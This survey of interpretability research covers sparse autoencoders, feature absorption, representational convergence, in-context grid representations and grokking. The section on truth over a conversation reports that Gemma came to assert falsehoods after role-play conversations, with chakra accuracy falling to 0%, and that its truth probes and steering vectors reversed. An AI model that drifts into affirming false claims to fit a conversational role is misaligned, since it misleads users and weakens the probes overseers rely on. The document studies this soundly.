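If large dictionaries contain combinations, it should be possible to break them into their parts. Leask and colleagues trained a second sparse autoencoder, which they call a meta-SAE, on the directions of the first one's latents instead of on the network's activations. It represents each of the 49,152 directions as a sum of about four directions, on average, from a list of 2,304. The latent for Albert Einstein decomposed into components for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E.

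A language model given only descriptions of a latent's components picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The components also closely resembled the latents of an ordinary autoencoder of about the same size. The same content can therefore appear as one unit in a large dictionary and as several in a small one.

This is good evidence that latents in large dictionaries aren't atomic, but it doesn't show which units are. The second autoencoder explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so the Einstein latent may well contain something specific to Einstein that the components miss. A third autoencoder could presumably break the components down further. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether networks have canonical units, meaning units that are unique, complete and atomic.

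### Why a general latent misses some of its cases

Researchers can still recognise the narrower latents that splitting produces. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found an error that is harder to notice. They looked for latents in Gemma 2 2B that track the first letter of a word. One latent seemed to activate on words that start with S, but it did not activate on "short", even though the model could name the word's first letter and a linear probe classified it correctly.

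A latent for the word "short" was active instead. The cosine between its direction and the probe's direction for S was only about a fifth of the general latent's, but it was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount of the S direction. Deleting this latent had a large effect on the model's answer, but the effect was no longer significant if Chanin and colleagues removed the S component from its direction beforehand. They call this absorption because the specific latent has absorbed part of the general one.

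Sparsity favours absorption for the same reason it favours many latents along a curve. One latent pointing in a vector's direction needs less total strength than two that add up to it. If "starts with S" and everything else about "short" are perpendicular and each need a strength of 1, a single latent for both needs a strength of only 1.41, compared with a total of 2 for separate latents. The general "starts with S" latent can then stay inactive for "short" and respond only to other words that start with S.

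Chanin and colleagues reproduced absorption in artificial data with four features. The general feature occurred in 25% of inputs, and the specific one in 5%, always together with the general one. For these two features, the average total strength is 0.30 with separate latents and 0.27 with absorption, and the trained autoencoder learned the absorbed version. When all four features occurred independently, it recovered all of them correctly.

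Absorption can happen whenever one category is a kind of another. Every penguin is a bird, so a latent for penguins can absorb the direction for birds and leave the "bird" latent active for robins but not for penguins. This gap arises because the autoencoder is trained to activate few latents at once, but a researcher might wrongly conclude that the network treats penguins as marginal birds. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in all of the hundreds of language-model autoencoders they tested, and it was more common in larger and sparser ones.

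### Different random starts

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders on the same network and the same data in the same order, changing only the random seed that sets the initial weights. They matched latents between the two autoencoders to maximize average similarity. A latent counted as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both matched the same counterpart with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. In Pythia-160M, with about 33,000 latents per autoencoder, 42% were shared, compared with 30% in Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000.

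Many of the unshared latents were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while its closest match in the other run responded to short pieces of longer, often non-English words. With nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of one run's latents still appeared in none of the other eight. A single run therefore misses many interpretable latents.

The overlap between seeds depends on the method. It fell as dictionaries grew and rose with longer training. Autoencoders that penalise total strength overlapped more than those that keep only the k largest strengths. Earlier studies of GPT-2, which used smaller dictionaries and the penalty, found that seeds shared more than 90% of latents. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) also reported that its training runs were robust to a change of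 seed, based on two seeds.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, asked whether the latents that vary matter. They trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2 and estimated the probability that each latent would reappear in another run. The average was about 0.75, but few latents were near the average: most reappeared in nearly every run, and a smaller group reappeared in almost none. (The average isn't directly comparable with Paulo and Belrose's percentages, because the network differs and only the decoder directions had to match.)

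The unstable latents mostly responded to word fragments, punctuation and similar details, while the stable ones more often responded to phrases or broader meanings. Unstable latents were also active less often, so Gerasimov and colleagues removed four of them for every stable one to make the comparison fair. Removing the stable latents still harmed both the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more.

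Runs can also divide up the same part of the activation space differently. In three dimensions, a direction at equal angles to three perpendicular axes has a cosine of only 0.58 with each, so it would count as missing from a dictionary of those axes, even though a combination of them reproduces it exactly. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable latents of different runs covered much the same subspace, even when few individual latents matched. Some of this overlap would occur by chance, because the subspace is large, with an effective dimension of about 60% of the whole space. But a classifier trained to recognise unstable latents from their directions in one run did about as well in another run, which suggests that chance doesn't explain all of the overlap.

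### The network or the tool

The strongest evidence that the problem lies in the autoencoder rather than the network comes from the experiment with artificial data. The correct list had four features, and the autoencoder failed to recover it once one feature depended on another. So an untidy list of latents is only weak evidence that a real network has no tidy list of features. Paulo and Belrose point out that the autoencoder's loss has many local minima, so training can stop at different solutions. Gerasimov and colleagues found that most of what matters for prediction is nonetheless stable. They also built more stable autoencoders from latents that recurred across runs, with almost no loss in reconstruction quality.

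Zhang, Lin and colleagues add to this case by showing that the region where several of an autoencoder's ReLU latents are all active is always convex, which means that it contains every point between any two of its points. If the activations for penguins lay in the middle of those for other birds, no such combination of latents could pick out all birds except penguins, however well the network's later layers distinguished penguins from other birds. They also argue that a latent that seems to mix unrelated concepts, such as tigers and cars, may seem mixed only because people have no word for the definite set of inputs it picks out.

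One can argue that even a perfect tool would not find a single list of concepts. Later layers receive only the activation vector. If "blue" plus "square" gives the same vector as "blue square", nothing in the vector makes one description correct and the other wrong. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) makes a related argument about concepts that lie on curves or surfaces. If a network represents the years of the twentieth century along a curve, one run might place its latents at the start of each decade and another in the middle. Both would describe the same curve, which has no preferred points.

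The way later layers use the vector might still favour one description. If they respond to blue in the same way whatever the shape, "blue" has a role in the network that "blue square" lacks. Interventions could test this. Standard sparse autoencoders learn only to reconstruct activations, so their training doesn't account for how later layers use them. The existing evidence therefore counts heavily against treating their latents as the network's inventory. The network could still have a weaker kind of inventory, a list of subspaces, each of which researchers could divide in more than one way.

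### Do different networks converge?

All the runs so far analysed the same trained network, so they do not show whether another network would learn the same concepts. Saxe and colleagues' small networks learned nearly the same similarities between items from different random starts, provided that the initial weights were small. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed something much broader, that as networks get larger and train on more data, their representations converge on a common representation of the world, even if some networks learn from text and others from images. They called this the Platonic representation hypothesis, after Plato's cave, whose prisoners see only shadows of real things. Text and images would likewise be different traces of one reality. For example, photographs and text both reflect the seasons, so an image model might arrange the months in the same circle as a language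 model, even if the two shared no training data.

*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) describes the original evidence and tests how far it extends. Huh and colleagues used 1,024 captioned Wikipedia images. For each one, they used a vision model to find the ten nearest images and a language model to find the ten captions nearest to its caption. The score is the share of the ten that the two lists have in common. When Koepke and colleagues replicated this with one language model, the score was 0.135, or about 1.35 shared neighbours out of ten, compared with 0.1 shared neighbours by chance. Huh and colleagues found that better language models had higher scores.

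Some measures of similarity give positive scores even to unrelated networks. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, identify two reasons. Activations with many dimensions can look similar by chance when there are few examples, and researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. If one network has 12 layers and the other has 32, that gives 384 chances for a high score. Larger networks tend to have more dimensions and more layers, so their scores can rise even if their representations don't converge.

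To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the captions so that they no longer belong to the images, and repeat the whole comparison many times. They take a threshold τ that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed, and rescale the real score s:

s′ = (s − τ) / (1 − τ), or 0 if s is below τ

A raw score of 0.40 becomes 0.33 if τ is 0.10, but only 0.14 if τ is 0.30. When Gröger and colleagues applied the correction to CKA, a common measure that compares the networks' similarities over all pairs of inputs, its correlation with the ranking of the language models by ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. For the score based on ten neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85. The networks increasingly agreed on which items are neighbours, but not on how far apart they are. Gröger and colleagues think this refines the hypothesis rather than refutes it.

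Koepke and colleagues doubt that the surviving agreement is very local. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 are about 1% of the collection, so a car's neighbours may be there only because the collection has nothing closer. In a collection of 15 million, the vision model can find cars in the same pose, while the language model finds captions about the same model of car. The agreement score between vision and language fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of vision models or pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 with the larger collections, so adding items doesn't inevitably cause such a drop. When the number of neighbours stayed at 1% of the collection as it grew, the agreement between vision and language remained stable.

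More recent language models that did better on tests of reasoning and knowledge also didn't show the increase in alignment that the original trend predicted. The trend partly continued on the measures closest to predicting text.

Longer captions increased the agreement between vision and language models, but only up to about 100 to 250 words. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of model share broad categories but organise the details differently. However, their own figures show that the disagreement isn't confined to fine detail within a category. They ranked the similarities between items in a standard set of photographs, once for a vision model and once for a language model, and measured how well the rankings agreed. Within single classes, the agreement was 77 to 85% of that between two vision models, but across all the photographs it was only 51 to 58%.

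Some of the agreement may not come from learning. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) found that untrained language models were more alike (a CKA of 0.864) than trained ones (0.612), and attributed part of the convergence to the models' shared architecture. Untrained models may also score higher because they mostly pass on similarities already present in the input, such as repeated words. If so, training makes the models less alike by adding processing that differs between them. The agreement also varies between inputs. *Modulating Cross-Modal Convergence with Single-Stimulus, Intra-Modal Dispersion* (2026) could raise or lower the alignment between vision and language by selecting particular images.

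Even perfect agreement between networks wouldn't settle what they represent. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects that alignment scores compare patterns of similarity without establishing what those patterns are about. Two networks could both group birds together because they respond to feathers, or because they respond to the sky in photographs and the word "sky" in captions, and a high score wouldn't show which. The same problem arises with the frog's nerve cell, since finding the same response in a second frog wouldn't show what the cell represents.

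### Does the world come with natural groupings?

John Wentworth, who works on the theory of abstraction, argues that different learners should find the same concepts because, in most physical systems, only a small summary of the details matters to anything far away. A gas contains an enormous number of molecules, but its temperature and pressure are enough to predict nearly everything about its effect on the rest of a room. Learners with limited capacity should therefore learn much the same summaries. According to his natural abstraction hypothesis, these are also the concepts that people use in everyday thought and language.

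Readers of Wittgenstein object that a summary is useful only for some purpose. A thermostat needs only the temperature, but a machine that could sort individual molecules would need their separate speeds. Gardeners use "weed" for plants they don't want, but botanists have no use for the category. Wittgenstein thought words get their meaning from their use in particular activities, which he called language games. These differ between communities and change over time. If concepts depend on such activities, there is no reason to expect one list to suit every learner. A defender of a single inventory can answer that concepts are not words, and that one word can pick out different natural groupings in different settings. But something still has to select the grouping, so the dependence on purpose remains.

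A better reply is that the world limits which groupings are useful for any purpose. The linear network of Saxe and colleagues can show how. Suppose it learns about chickens, sparrows, cows and mice. Chickens and sparrows share b biological properties, and cows and mice share b others. Chickens and cows share c properties to do with cooking, and sparrows and mice share c others. No other pair shares anything. The possible ways to split the four animals into two pairs then have these eigenvalues:

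| Split | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|
| Chickens and sparrows / cows and mice | 2b |
| Chickens and cows / sparrows and mice | 2c |
| Chickens and mice / sparrows and cows | 0 |

If the task is mostly about biology (say, b = 3 and c = 1), the network first learns to separate birds from mammals. If it is mostly about cooking (b = 1 and c = 3), the network first learns to separate the animals that people usually eat from those they don't. Neither task makes the network group chickens with mice, because no property supports that grouping.

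The dispute is partly about how much learners' purposes vary. Almost any learner that acts in the physical world has to predict how solid objects move, so "object" is a good candidate for a shared concept. "Weed" is a poor candidate, and moral concepts may be too, if many different sets of values are compatible with the same facts. A weak form of Wentworth's hypothesis, that many learners share some abstractions, therefore seems more plausible than a strong form, that they share nearly all of them.

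Comparisons between vision and language models are a weak test of either form. People wrote the captions, chose what to photograph and decided which pictures belonged in an encyclopedia. If two networks trained on such data both have a category of birds, this could be because birds are a natural grouping, or because people find them worth writing about and photographing. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to compare networks whose data and tasks depend much less on human interests.

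## How context changes a category

The activations for a word depend on the preceding text, so context can change how a network groups a word or statement. This can happen in three ways that are easy to confuse.

Context can select among the senses of a word that the model learned in training. "Bank" means one thing in "We fished from the bank" and another in "She asked for a loan at the bank". Suppose the vector for "bank" starts as (1, 1), with the first coordinate for rivers and the second for money. Attention to "fished" might add (1, −1), giving (2, 0), and attention to "loan" might add (−1, 1), giving (0, 2).

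Context can also create a grouping that the model did not learn in training. If a text puts "apple" next to "bird" hundreds of times, the model may form similar representations of the two words within that text, even though little in its training connects them.

Finally, context can change what an existing direction indicates. For example, OthelloGPT's direction for "mine" indicates black discs on black's turn and white discs on white's. If a direction for truth switched in a similar way, a probe might score true statements high early in a conversation and false ones high later. If the direction reversed completely, the abstraction score (the cosine between a concept's directions in two contexts) would be −1.

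The weights are the same in all three cases, so the difference matters mostly to people who read or steer the activations. A probe for riverbanks should still work when "bank" changes its sense, because its score should change too. A probe will miss a grouping that exists only in one text. If a direction changes what it indicates, the probe will still produce confident predictions, but they will be wrong.

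### A grid made of unrelated words

The best-known evidence that context can build a grouping comes from Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR* (short for "in-context learning of representations"). (This is Core Francisco Park, not the Kiho Park who worked on linear representations.) They placed 16 common words, such as "apple", "bird" and "sand", at random on a four-by-four grid. They then generated random walks, in which each step moves to a word directly above, below or beside the current one. Llama 3.1 8B received only the resulting list of words. To continue the list correctly, it had to name a word next to the last one on the grid.

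Park and colleagues averaged each word's activations over the 50 most recent positions in the list, then plotted the averages along the two directions of greatest variation (the first two principal components). The plot had no clear order after a short walk, but after a long enough one, the words were arranged roughly as they were on the grid. In a similar experiment with words on a ring, "apple" and "orange" were close together in layer 6, as their usual meanings would suggest. By layer 26 they were on opposite sides, as they were on the ring.

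To measure this without relying on plots, they used a quantity called Dirichlet energy, which is low when neighbours on the grid have similar activations. Counting each pair of neighbours once, it is

E = Σ |hᵢ − hⱼ|²

where hᵢ and hⱼ are the average activations of two neighbouring words. Suppose three words form a row, apple–bird–car, and their activations have a single coordinate. If the coordinates are 0, 3 and 1, the energy is 9 + 4 = 13. If they are 0, 1 and 2, in the order of the row, it is 1 + 1 = 2. A model could also reach zero by giving every word the same activations, so Park and colleagues repeated the measurement after rescaling the activations to a standard spread, with similar but noisier results. In both versions the energy reached its minimum shortly before the model's predictions began to improve quickly. They concluded that the model first works out the structure and then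 uses it.

The words in the grid had few ordinary relations to one another. Park and colleagues ran a harder test by putting the days of the week on a ring in a scrambled order. The usual ring, with Tuesday next to Monday, stayed in the first two principal components, and the scrambled ring appeared in the third and fourth. With enough context, the model nevertheless predicted days according to the scrambled ring. Context had added a new arrangement without removing the old one, which still accounted for more of the differences between the days.

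### Does the model use the grid?

Park and colleagues ran a preliminary test of whether these arrangements affect the output. They took the activations for the last word in a walk and changed their first two principal components to match those of another word. On the grid, the model's top prediction was then a neighbour of that other word 57% of the time, compared with 17% without the change. Changing three components raised the figure to 68%. So the components affect the predictions but don't fully explain them.

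*In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* argues that the grid is a by-product. An induction circuit predicts that whatever followed a word earlier will follow it again. Every step of a walk leads to a neighbour, so this prediction is always valid, and the model doesn't need a map to make it. The circuit uses two kinds of attention heads, which are parallel attention operations within a layer. Previous-token heads copy information about each word into the position after it, and induction heads use that information to find what followed the current word last time.

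Switching off heads in Llama supports this explanation of the predictions. The model normally gave valid next words a total probability of about 0.90. This fell to about 0.40 without its top 32 induction heads and about 0.30 without its top 32 previous-token heads, but only to about 0.85 without 32 other heads chosen at random. The grid disappeared without the previous-token heads but remained without the induction heads, so a clear grid is not enough for good predictions.

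Previous-token heads could produce the grid by mixing each word's vector with that of the word before it, which in a walk is always a neighbour. Suppose ten words on a ring start with unrelated vectors of length 1, and the average of its two neighbours' vectors is added to each. The cosine between neighbours rises from 0 to 0.67, and between words two steps apart to 0.17, while it stays at 0 for words further apart. The months also form a circle because their similarity falls with distance around a ring. In the blog post's simulation, one round of mixing turned 16 random vectors into a recognisable four-by-four grid.

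This may also explain the effect of Park and colleagues' intervention. Moving the activations towards another word could change which word the induction heads look up, which would change the prediction even if the model didn't use the grid. But mixing alone doesn't explain why the grid appears so late. Previous-token heads work from the start of the text, and the averages always cover the same number of recent positions, so a longer walk doesn't smooth them further.

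Hosseini, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models*, offer some evidence against copying. They tested Gemma 2 27B on short walks that contained no run of four words from the earlier text. The model still favoured the right neighbours, and it did hardly any better when the whole test walk had occurred before. This rules out copying of long passages, but an induction circuit needs only pairs of words, and the test walks could still repeat pairs from the earlier text.

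A useful map should help with tasks other than continuing the walk. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) confirmed that the arrangements form in four open models and then tested whether the models could use them. When the walk was in the user's message and the model had to give the next word in its reply, a few tokens later, predictions became much less reliable, even though the arrangement was just as clear as before.

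They also set a task that does require a map. After the walk, the model saw examples of a rule, such as pairing each word with the word two squares below it, and had to apply the rule to a new word. On the four-by-four grid, the models reached about 40% accuracy. Some exceeded 75% when the prompt listed every word's coordinates, so difficulty with the rule explains only part of the failure. The words' activations also matched the grid less closely in the examples than in the walk. Reasoning models from 2025, including GPT-5, did better when the words lay on a line, but their accuracy collapsed on grids, though later models may do better.

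Lepori and colleagues call such representations inert, meaning that the information is present but the model doesn't use it for the task at hand. The grid does poorly on recurrence, one mark of a concept-like category, because it fades when the same words appear in a new task. Its effect on the output is also limited. Activations can therefore take on a new structure without giving the model a concept it can apply elsewhere.

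### Truth over the course of a conversation

A truth direction is a better candidate for a stable category because it separates true from false statements on many subjects. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether such a direction still does this after a long conversation. They mainly used the chat model Gemma 3 27B.

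Researchers wrote yes/no questions, half with "yes" as the true answer and half with "no". They ran the model on each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and recorded its activations at the answer. They then trained a probe on these activations to distinguish true answers from false ones. Supplying both answers let them measure how the model represented an answer it would not have given on its own.

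For a question q with the true answer a⁺ and the false answer a⁻, let φ be the probe's score for an answer. The margin adds up the differences between the scores:

margin = Σ [φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻)]

A positive margin means that the probe separates the answers correctly on balance, and a negative one means that it has them the wrong way round. Here are two invented questions with invented scores, before and after a conversation about the spiritual power of chakras:

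| Question | Before: true answer | Before: false answer | Difference | After: true answer | After: false answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do chakras show up on X-rays? (No) | 2.0 | −1.5 | 3.5 | −1.0 | 1.5 | −2.5 |
| Do some yoga traditions teach about chakras? (Yes) | 1.0 | −0.5 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 |

The margin falls from 5.0 to −1.5, but the probe still gets the second question right, so a negative margin doesn't mean that every answer has reversed. Lowering all the scores by the same amount would leave the margin unchanged, because it depends only on differences. A general preference for "yes" would also leave it unchanged, because adding 1 to every "yes" score would reduce the first difference by 1 and increase the second by 1. This is a good reason to balance the questions.

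Lampinen and colleagues used a conversation of three short exchanges in which the user announced that it was opposite day and the model gave two absurd answers, such as that the Earth is larger than the sun. After this conversation, a probe trained on ordinary questions scored false answers to new science questions above true ones. A direction for ethical answers also reversed. They suspected that these probes had learned to detect the answer the model was supposed to give, which is usually the true or ethical one.

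In the later experiments they therefore trained the truth probe on each question both with no earlier text and on opposite day. The labels always followed the facts, so a direction that only tracked the expected answer would fail on one half of the training set.

They then replayed two conversations that Gemma had not produced, presenting the assistant's lines as Gemma's own. In one, published earlier, a model discusses whether it is conscious. In the other, a model praises the power of chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. The margin for general facts, such as whether sound travels through a vacuum, stayed roughly the same throughout both, but the margin for questions about the conversation's topic became negative.

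The model's own answers changed in the same pattern. After the chakras conversation, its accuracy fell from 78% to 0% on questions about chakras, but only from 99% to 95% on general facts. When Lampinen and colleagues held the consciousness conversation with Gemma itself, the margin reversed in much the same way, so the effect doesn't depend on who wrote the lines.

In another script, two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious. After a few turns the margin switched back and forth, depending on which side the model was playing. Stories had a much weaker effect than the conversations. The margin barely moved when the user asked for science fiction and the assistant replied with a story about a civilisation inside the sun. It moved somewhat more after a story about a language model that becomes conscious.

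The 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 showed a similar but weaker reversal, and the 4-billion version showed little change, perhaps because the smallest model uses long context less. Qwen3 14B, a model from another family, answered the consciousness questions at near chance from the start, so Lampinen and colleagues could repeat only the opposite-day test on it.

Steering can go wrong in a similar way. In this experiment, a direction in the model's activations just before the answer predicted whether the answer would be "yes". Without any earlier text, adding this vector made the model more likely to say "yes" to questions about chakras. After the chakras conversation, adding it made the model more likely to say "no". On the consciousness questions, the vector had a similar effect before and after the conversation. A steering vector that works in one long conversation may therefore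 fail in another. Researchers who label the latents of a sparse autoencoder face the same problem because they usually assume that each label holds throughout a text.

### What the reversal means

The two-sided argument makes it unlikely that the model's category of true statements changed to include claims about the power of chakras, at least if we expect categories to last for more than one turn. When the user said that the chakras conversation had been an evaluation and the assistant criticised its earlier answers, the margin also quickly moved much of the way back, though it stayed below zero. The stable margin for general facts does fit a change of category, because general facts would have reversed as well if the direction had simply come to mean "false".

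Lampinen and colleagues prefer the explanation that the model tracks what its current role would assert. This accounts for the switching between two sides and for the similar results with replayed and genuine conversations. It also explains why stories have less effect, since someone who writes a story about people living in the sun is not claiming that they exist. General facts stay in the same category because even a believer in chakras would deny that sound travels through a vacuum.

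Not every kind of role-play has this effect. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026), Sturgeon, Africa and Black had Llama 3.3 70B play 15 characters from the past, including Darwin. They applied truth probes to false claims that the character would have believed, such as that a luminiferous aether transmits light. Prompting made the model identify itself as the character every time but changed the truth scores little. Even fine-tuning on in-character answers raised the scores of these claims by only 0.05, on a scale where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1.

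The roles still had some effect, since the characters' false beliefs scored higher than false claims on the same topics that the characters would have rejected. Under prompting, this held for all 15 characters. But overall, the model seemed to keep representing what is true while it wrote as someone who disagreed.

Several differences between the studies could explain why the probe reversed in only one of them. Sturgeon and colleagues mostly told the model who it was, whereas in Lampinen and colleagues' conversations the assistant asserted the disputed claims turn after turn. The probes also scored different things, answers to questions in one study and whole statements in the other. Using both probes on the same conversations would help separate these explanations.

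The probe may also never have measured factuality. The opposite-day result strongly suggests this for the probe trained only on ordinary questions. The case is weaker for the improved probe, but still plausible. Suppose an answer's activations carry one signal for whether the answer is true and another for whether the model would give it in its current role. The probe's score is the truth signal plus 0.8 times the role signal. For a true answer in an ordinary context, both signals are 1 and the score is 1.8. If opposite day lowers the role signal to −0.5, the score is still positive, at 0.6. If the chakras conversation lowers it to −1.5, the score falls to −0.2, even though the truth signal hasn't changed.

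A probe can therefore pass the opposite-day control and still depend partly on the role. In that case the model does track its role, but "factuality" is the wrong name for the direction. This is more likely if, as *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) proposes, models have many truth directions, some that work in every domain and others that work in only one. Training the probe on general facts plus one kind of reversal may not find the most general direction.

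*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) points out that in several data sets for lie detectors, the instructions alone reveal whether an answer is honest, so a probe can succeed by recognising the instructions. This common flaw does not affect the improved probe, because Lampinen and colleagues used both a true and a false answer to every question in both contexts. The context by itself therefore didn't predict the label.

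The evidence best supports the view that the direction tracks, at least in part, what the current role would assert. It is unknown whether Gemma also keeps a separate, stable record of the facts during these conversations. The steering experiment doesn't settle this, because it used a different direction, measured before the answer rather than at the answer. Lampinen and colleagues note that they have no straightforward way to test whether the original direction affects the output, since they measured it after the answer was already there.

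### What stays the same

A defender of stable concepts can accept that the activations for a word move with the context, provided that they move in an orderly way. Hu and colleagues measured this in 23 models that had only been pretrained. They placed about 1,000 words in a neutral sentence and in five others that drew attention to the word's category, its sensory properties, a typical situation, the feelings it evokes or general knowledge about it. For each word w and context τ, they computed the displacement from the neutral context τ₀:

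φ(w, τ) = r(w, τ) − r(w, τ₀)

where r is the word's activation vector. (This φ is a vector, unlike the probe's score in the margin.) No single direction accounted for more than about 15% of the variation in the displacements, so adding one fixed vector to every word would be a poor substitute for changing the context. But the displacements were not random. Words for concrete things tended to move in more uniform directions than abstract words, and words with many close relatives in meaning tended to move less. These correlations were modest, mostly between −0.2 and −0.4.

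Similarities between displacements in one model also helped predict displacements in another. Hu and colleagues left out some of the words and predicted how far and in which direction each would move in a second model. Each prediction was an average of the other words' displacements in the second model, weighted by how similar their displacements were to the missing word's in the first. For example, suppose that in the first model the displacement of "robin" has a similarity of 0.8 to that of "sparrow" and 0.2 to that of "hammer". If "sparrow" moves by (1, 0) in the second model and "hammer" by (0, 1), the prediction for "robin" is (0.8, 0.2). These predictions were consistently better than predictions with shuffled weights.

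A word's activations in different sentences were also related in similar ways across models. Hu and colleagues took 100 Wikipedia sentences for each of 40 words and compared the word's activations in every pair of sentences. For most pairs of models, these similarity patterns had a CKA above 0.7 at matching depths. If "bank" behaves like these words, two models should group its uses in largely the same way, even though their activations have different coordinates.

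This is good evidence that context affects different models similarly, but weaker evidence that relations between concepts are stable within one model. Two models could relate "chicken" to "sparrow" in a field guide and to "beef" in a recipe in exactly the same way, even if both relations changed from one text to the other. Hu and colleagues' sentences also drew on the words' ordinary meanings. In Park and colleagues' walks, which did not draw on those meanings, "apple" and "orange" moved from close together to opposite sides of a ring. Relations between concepts may be stable only as long as the context keeps the words' ordinary meanings.

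The task also affects how context changes the geometry. Hosseini and colleagues treated a text as a path through the activation space, with one point per token, and measured how sharply the path turned. If one step is (1, 0) and the next is (1, 1), the path turns by 45 degrees. A straighter path might make the next token easier to predict, because the model could extend the line. In the middle layers of Gemma 2 27B, paths were much straighter for natural text than for the same words in random order. When the text was a walk on a six-by-six grid of words, the paths became straighter as the walk got longer.

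Across five lengths of context, straightness had a correlation of 0.99 with the scores the model gave to valid neighbours, but with only five points, any two quantities that grow steadily with context would be highly correlated. The results from tasks with a few worked examples are more informative. In those tasks, paths became straighter only where the prompt repeated a fixed layout, and changes in straightness did not correspond to how well the model solved the task. Hosseini and colleagues conclude that models use different mechanisms for different kinds of context. A measure that captures the effect of context in a random walk may therefore not capture its effect in a conversation.

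Some directions keep the same role even when their effects vary. In *The Geometry of Contextual Relations*, Zhou (2026) gave models lists of facts such as "Alice eats the apple. Bob eats the pear." He measured how the activations changed when the question switched from what Alice eats to what Bob eats, and averaged this change over many lists. He then added the average change to the activations for a question about the first fact in a new list of four, with other names and foods. Across tests of every possible switch between the four facts, Qwen2.5-7B answered with the intended fact 84% of the time, a Gemma model 54%, and a Llama model 36%. Random vectors of the same length almost never produced the intended answer.

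The vector in this example points to the second fact mentioned, and the list determines what that fact is. Someone who labelled the vector by its effect on the answer would call it "pear" in one list and "amaranth" in another, and might conclude that its meaning had changed. Similarly, "factual" may be the wrong label for the direction that Lampinen and colleagues found, which may represent a more stable property, such as "what the current speaker would assert". Researchers could test this by fitting a direction for that property on some roles and checking whether it correctly predicts what other roles assert.

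## What networks compute when they learn arithmetic

The truth direction in Gemma is hard to name, because researchers can't say in advance how it should behave in every conversation. Arithmetic is easier to check because every sum has a known answer, including sums that never appeared in training. This makes it a clear test of whether a network has learned a rule or memorized individual cases.

### A network that generalises late

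Yang's transformers, which added numbers modulo 97, fit their training examples long before they could solve new ones. Power and colleagues first reported this delay, known as grokking, in 2022.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what one such network had learned. They trained it to add modulo 113, so that 100 + 20 gives 7, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. The network had memorised the training sums after about 1,400 epochs (passes through the training set), but its accuracy on the other sums stayed low until around epoch 10,000 and then rose to nearly 100%. Memorising the training sums could not have given it the answers to the remaining 70%, so by then it had to be doing something else.

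It places each number on a circle, like the hours on a clock face, and adds by rotating. For a frequency k, the number a sits at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113, so k is how many times the numbers from 0 to 112 wind round the circle. The network stores the cosine and sine of this angle and combines those of the two inputs:

cos w(a + b) = cos wa · cos wb − sin wa · sin wb
sin w(a + b) = sin wa · cos wb + cos wa · sin wb

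It then scores every possible answer c:

score(c) = cos w(a + b) · cos wc + sin w(a + b) · sin wc = cos w(a + b − c)

The score is highest when c equals a + b, because the cosine of 0 is 1.

On a clock with 12 hours and k = 1, each hour is 30 degrees. To add 9 and 5, the network starts with 270 degrees (cosine 0, sine −1) and 150 degrees (cosine −0.87, sine 0.5). The identities give 0.5 for the cosine of the sum and 0.87 for its sine, which is the point at 60 degrees, or two o'clock. The correct answer, 2, gets a score of 1. Its neighbours, 1 and 3, each get 0.87, and 8, on the opposite side of the clock, gets −1.

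The scoring step is easy for a network, because cos wc and sin wc are fixed numbers that the output weights can store. The products in the first step are harder, since an ordinary unit only adds up weighted inputs. Nanda and colleagues found that attention does much of this multiplication. In two of the four attention heads, the share of attention that goes to a instead of b is a wave in a and b. This share multiplies what the head reads from each number, which is another wave of the same frequency.

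### Why one circle is not enough

With 113 numbers on the circle, the nearest wrong answer scores 0.998, barely below the right one. The gap is the same at every frequency because 113 is prime, so changing the frequency only reorders the numbers over the same 113 positions. Different frequencies put different wrong answers next to the right one, so adding their scores together widens the gap. The network uses five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

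| Distance from the right answer | Frequency 14 | Frequency 35 | All five, weighted equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 8 | 0.998 | −0.990 | 1.4 |
| 16 | 0.994 | 0.962 | 2.6 |

Across all five frequencies, the right answer scores 5 and no wrong answer scores more than 2.6, so the right answer leads by at least 2.4. With a single frequency, the scores would have to be about 1,500 times larger to produce the same lead, and weight decay discourages the large weights this would require. When Nanda and colleagues trained four more networks from other random starts, each carried out the same procedure with three or four frequencies, mostly different ones.

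### Evidence from removing frequencies

To test whether the waves in the activations were just a by-product, Nanda and colleagues removed parts of the network's computation. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output scores made the loss much worse, while removing all the other frequencies lowered it by 70%. They also deleted ten directions from the hidden layer's activations, a cosine and a sine for each frequency. The loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than giving all 113 answers the same probability (4.73). The five waves explain 95% of the variation in the scores. The rest seems to be mostly noise, because the loss falls when the formula's scores replace the network's own.

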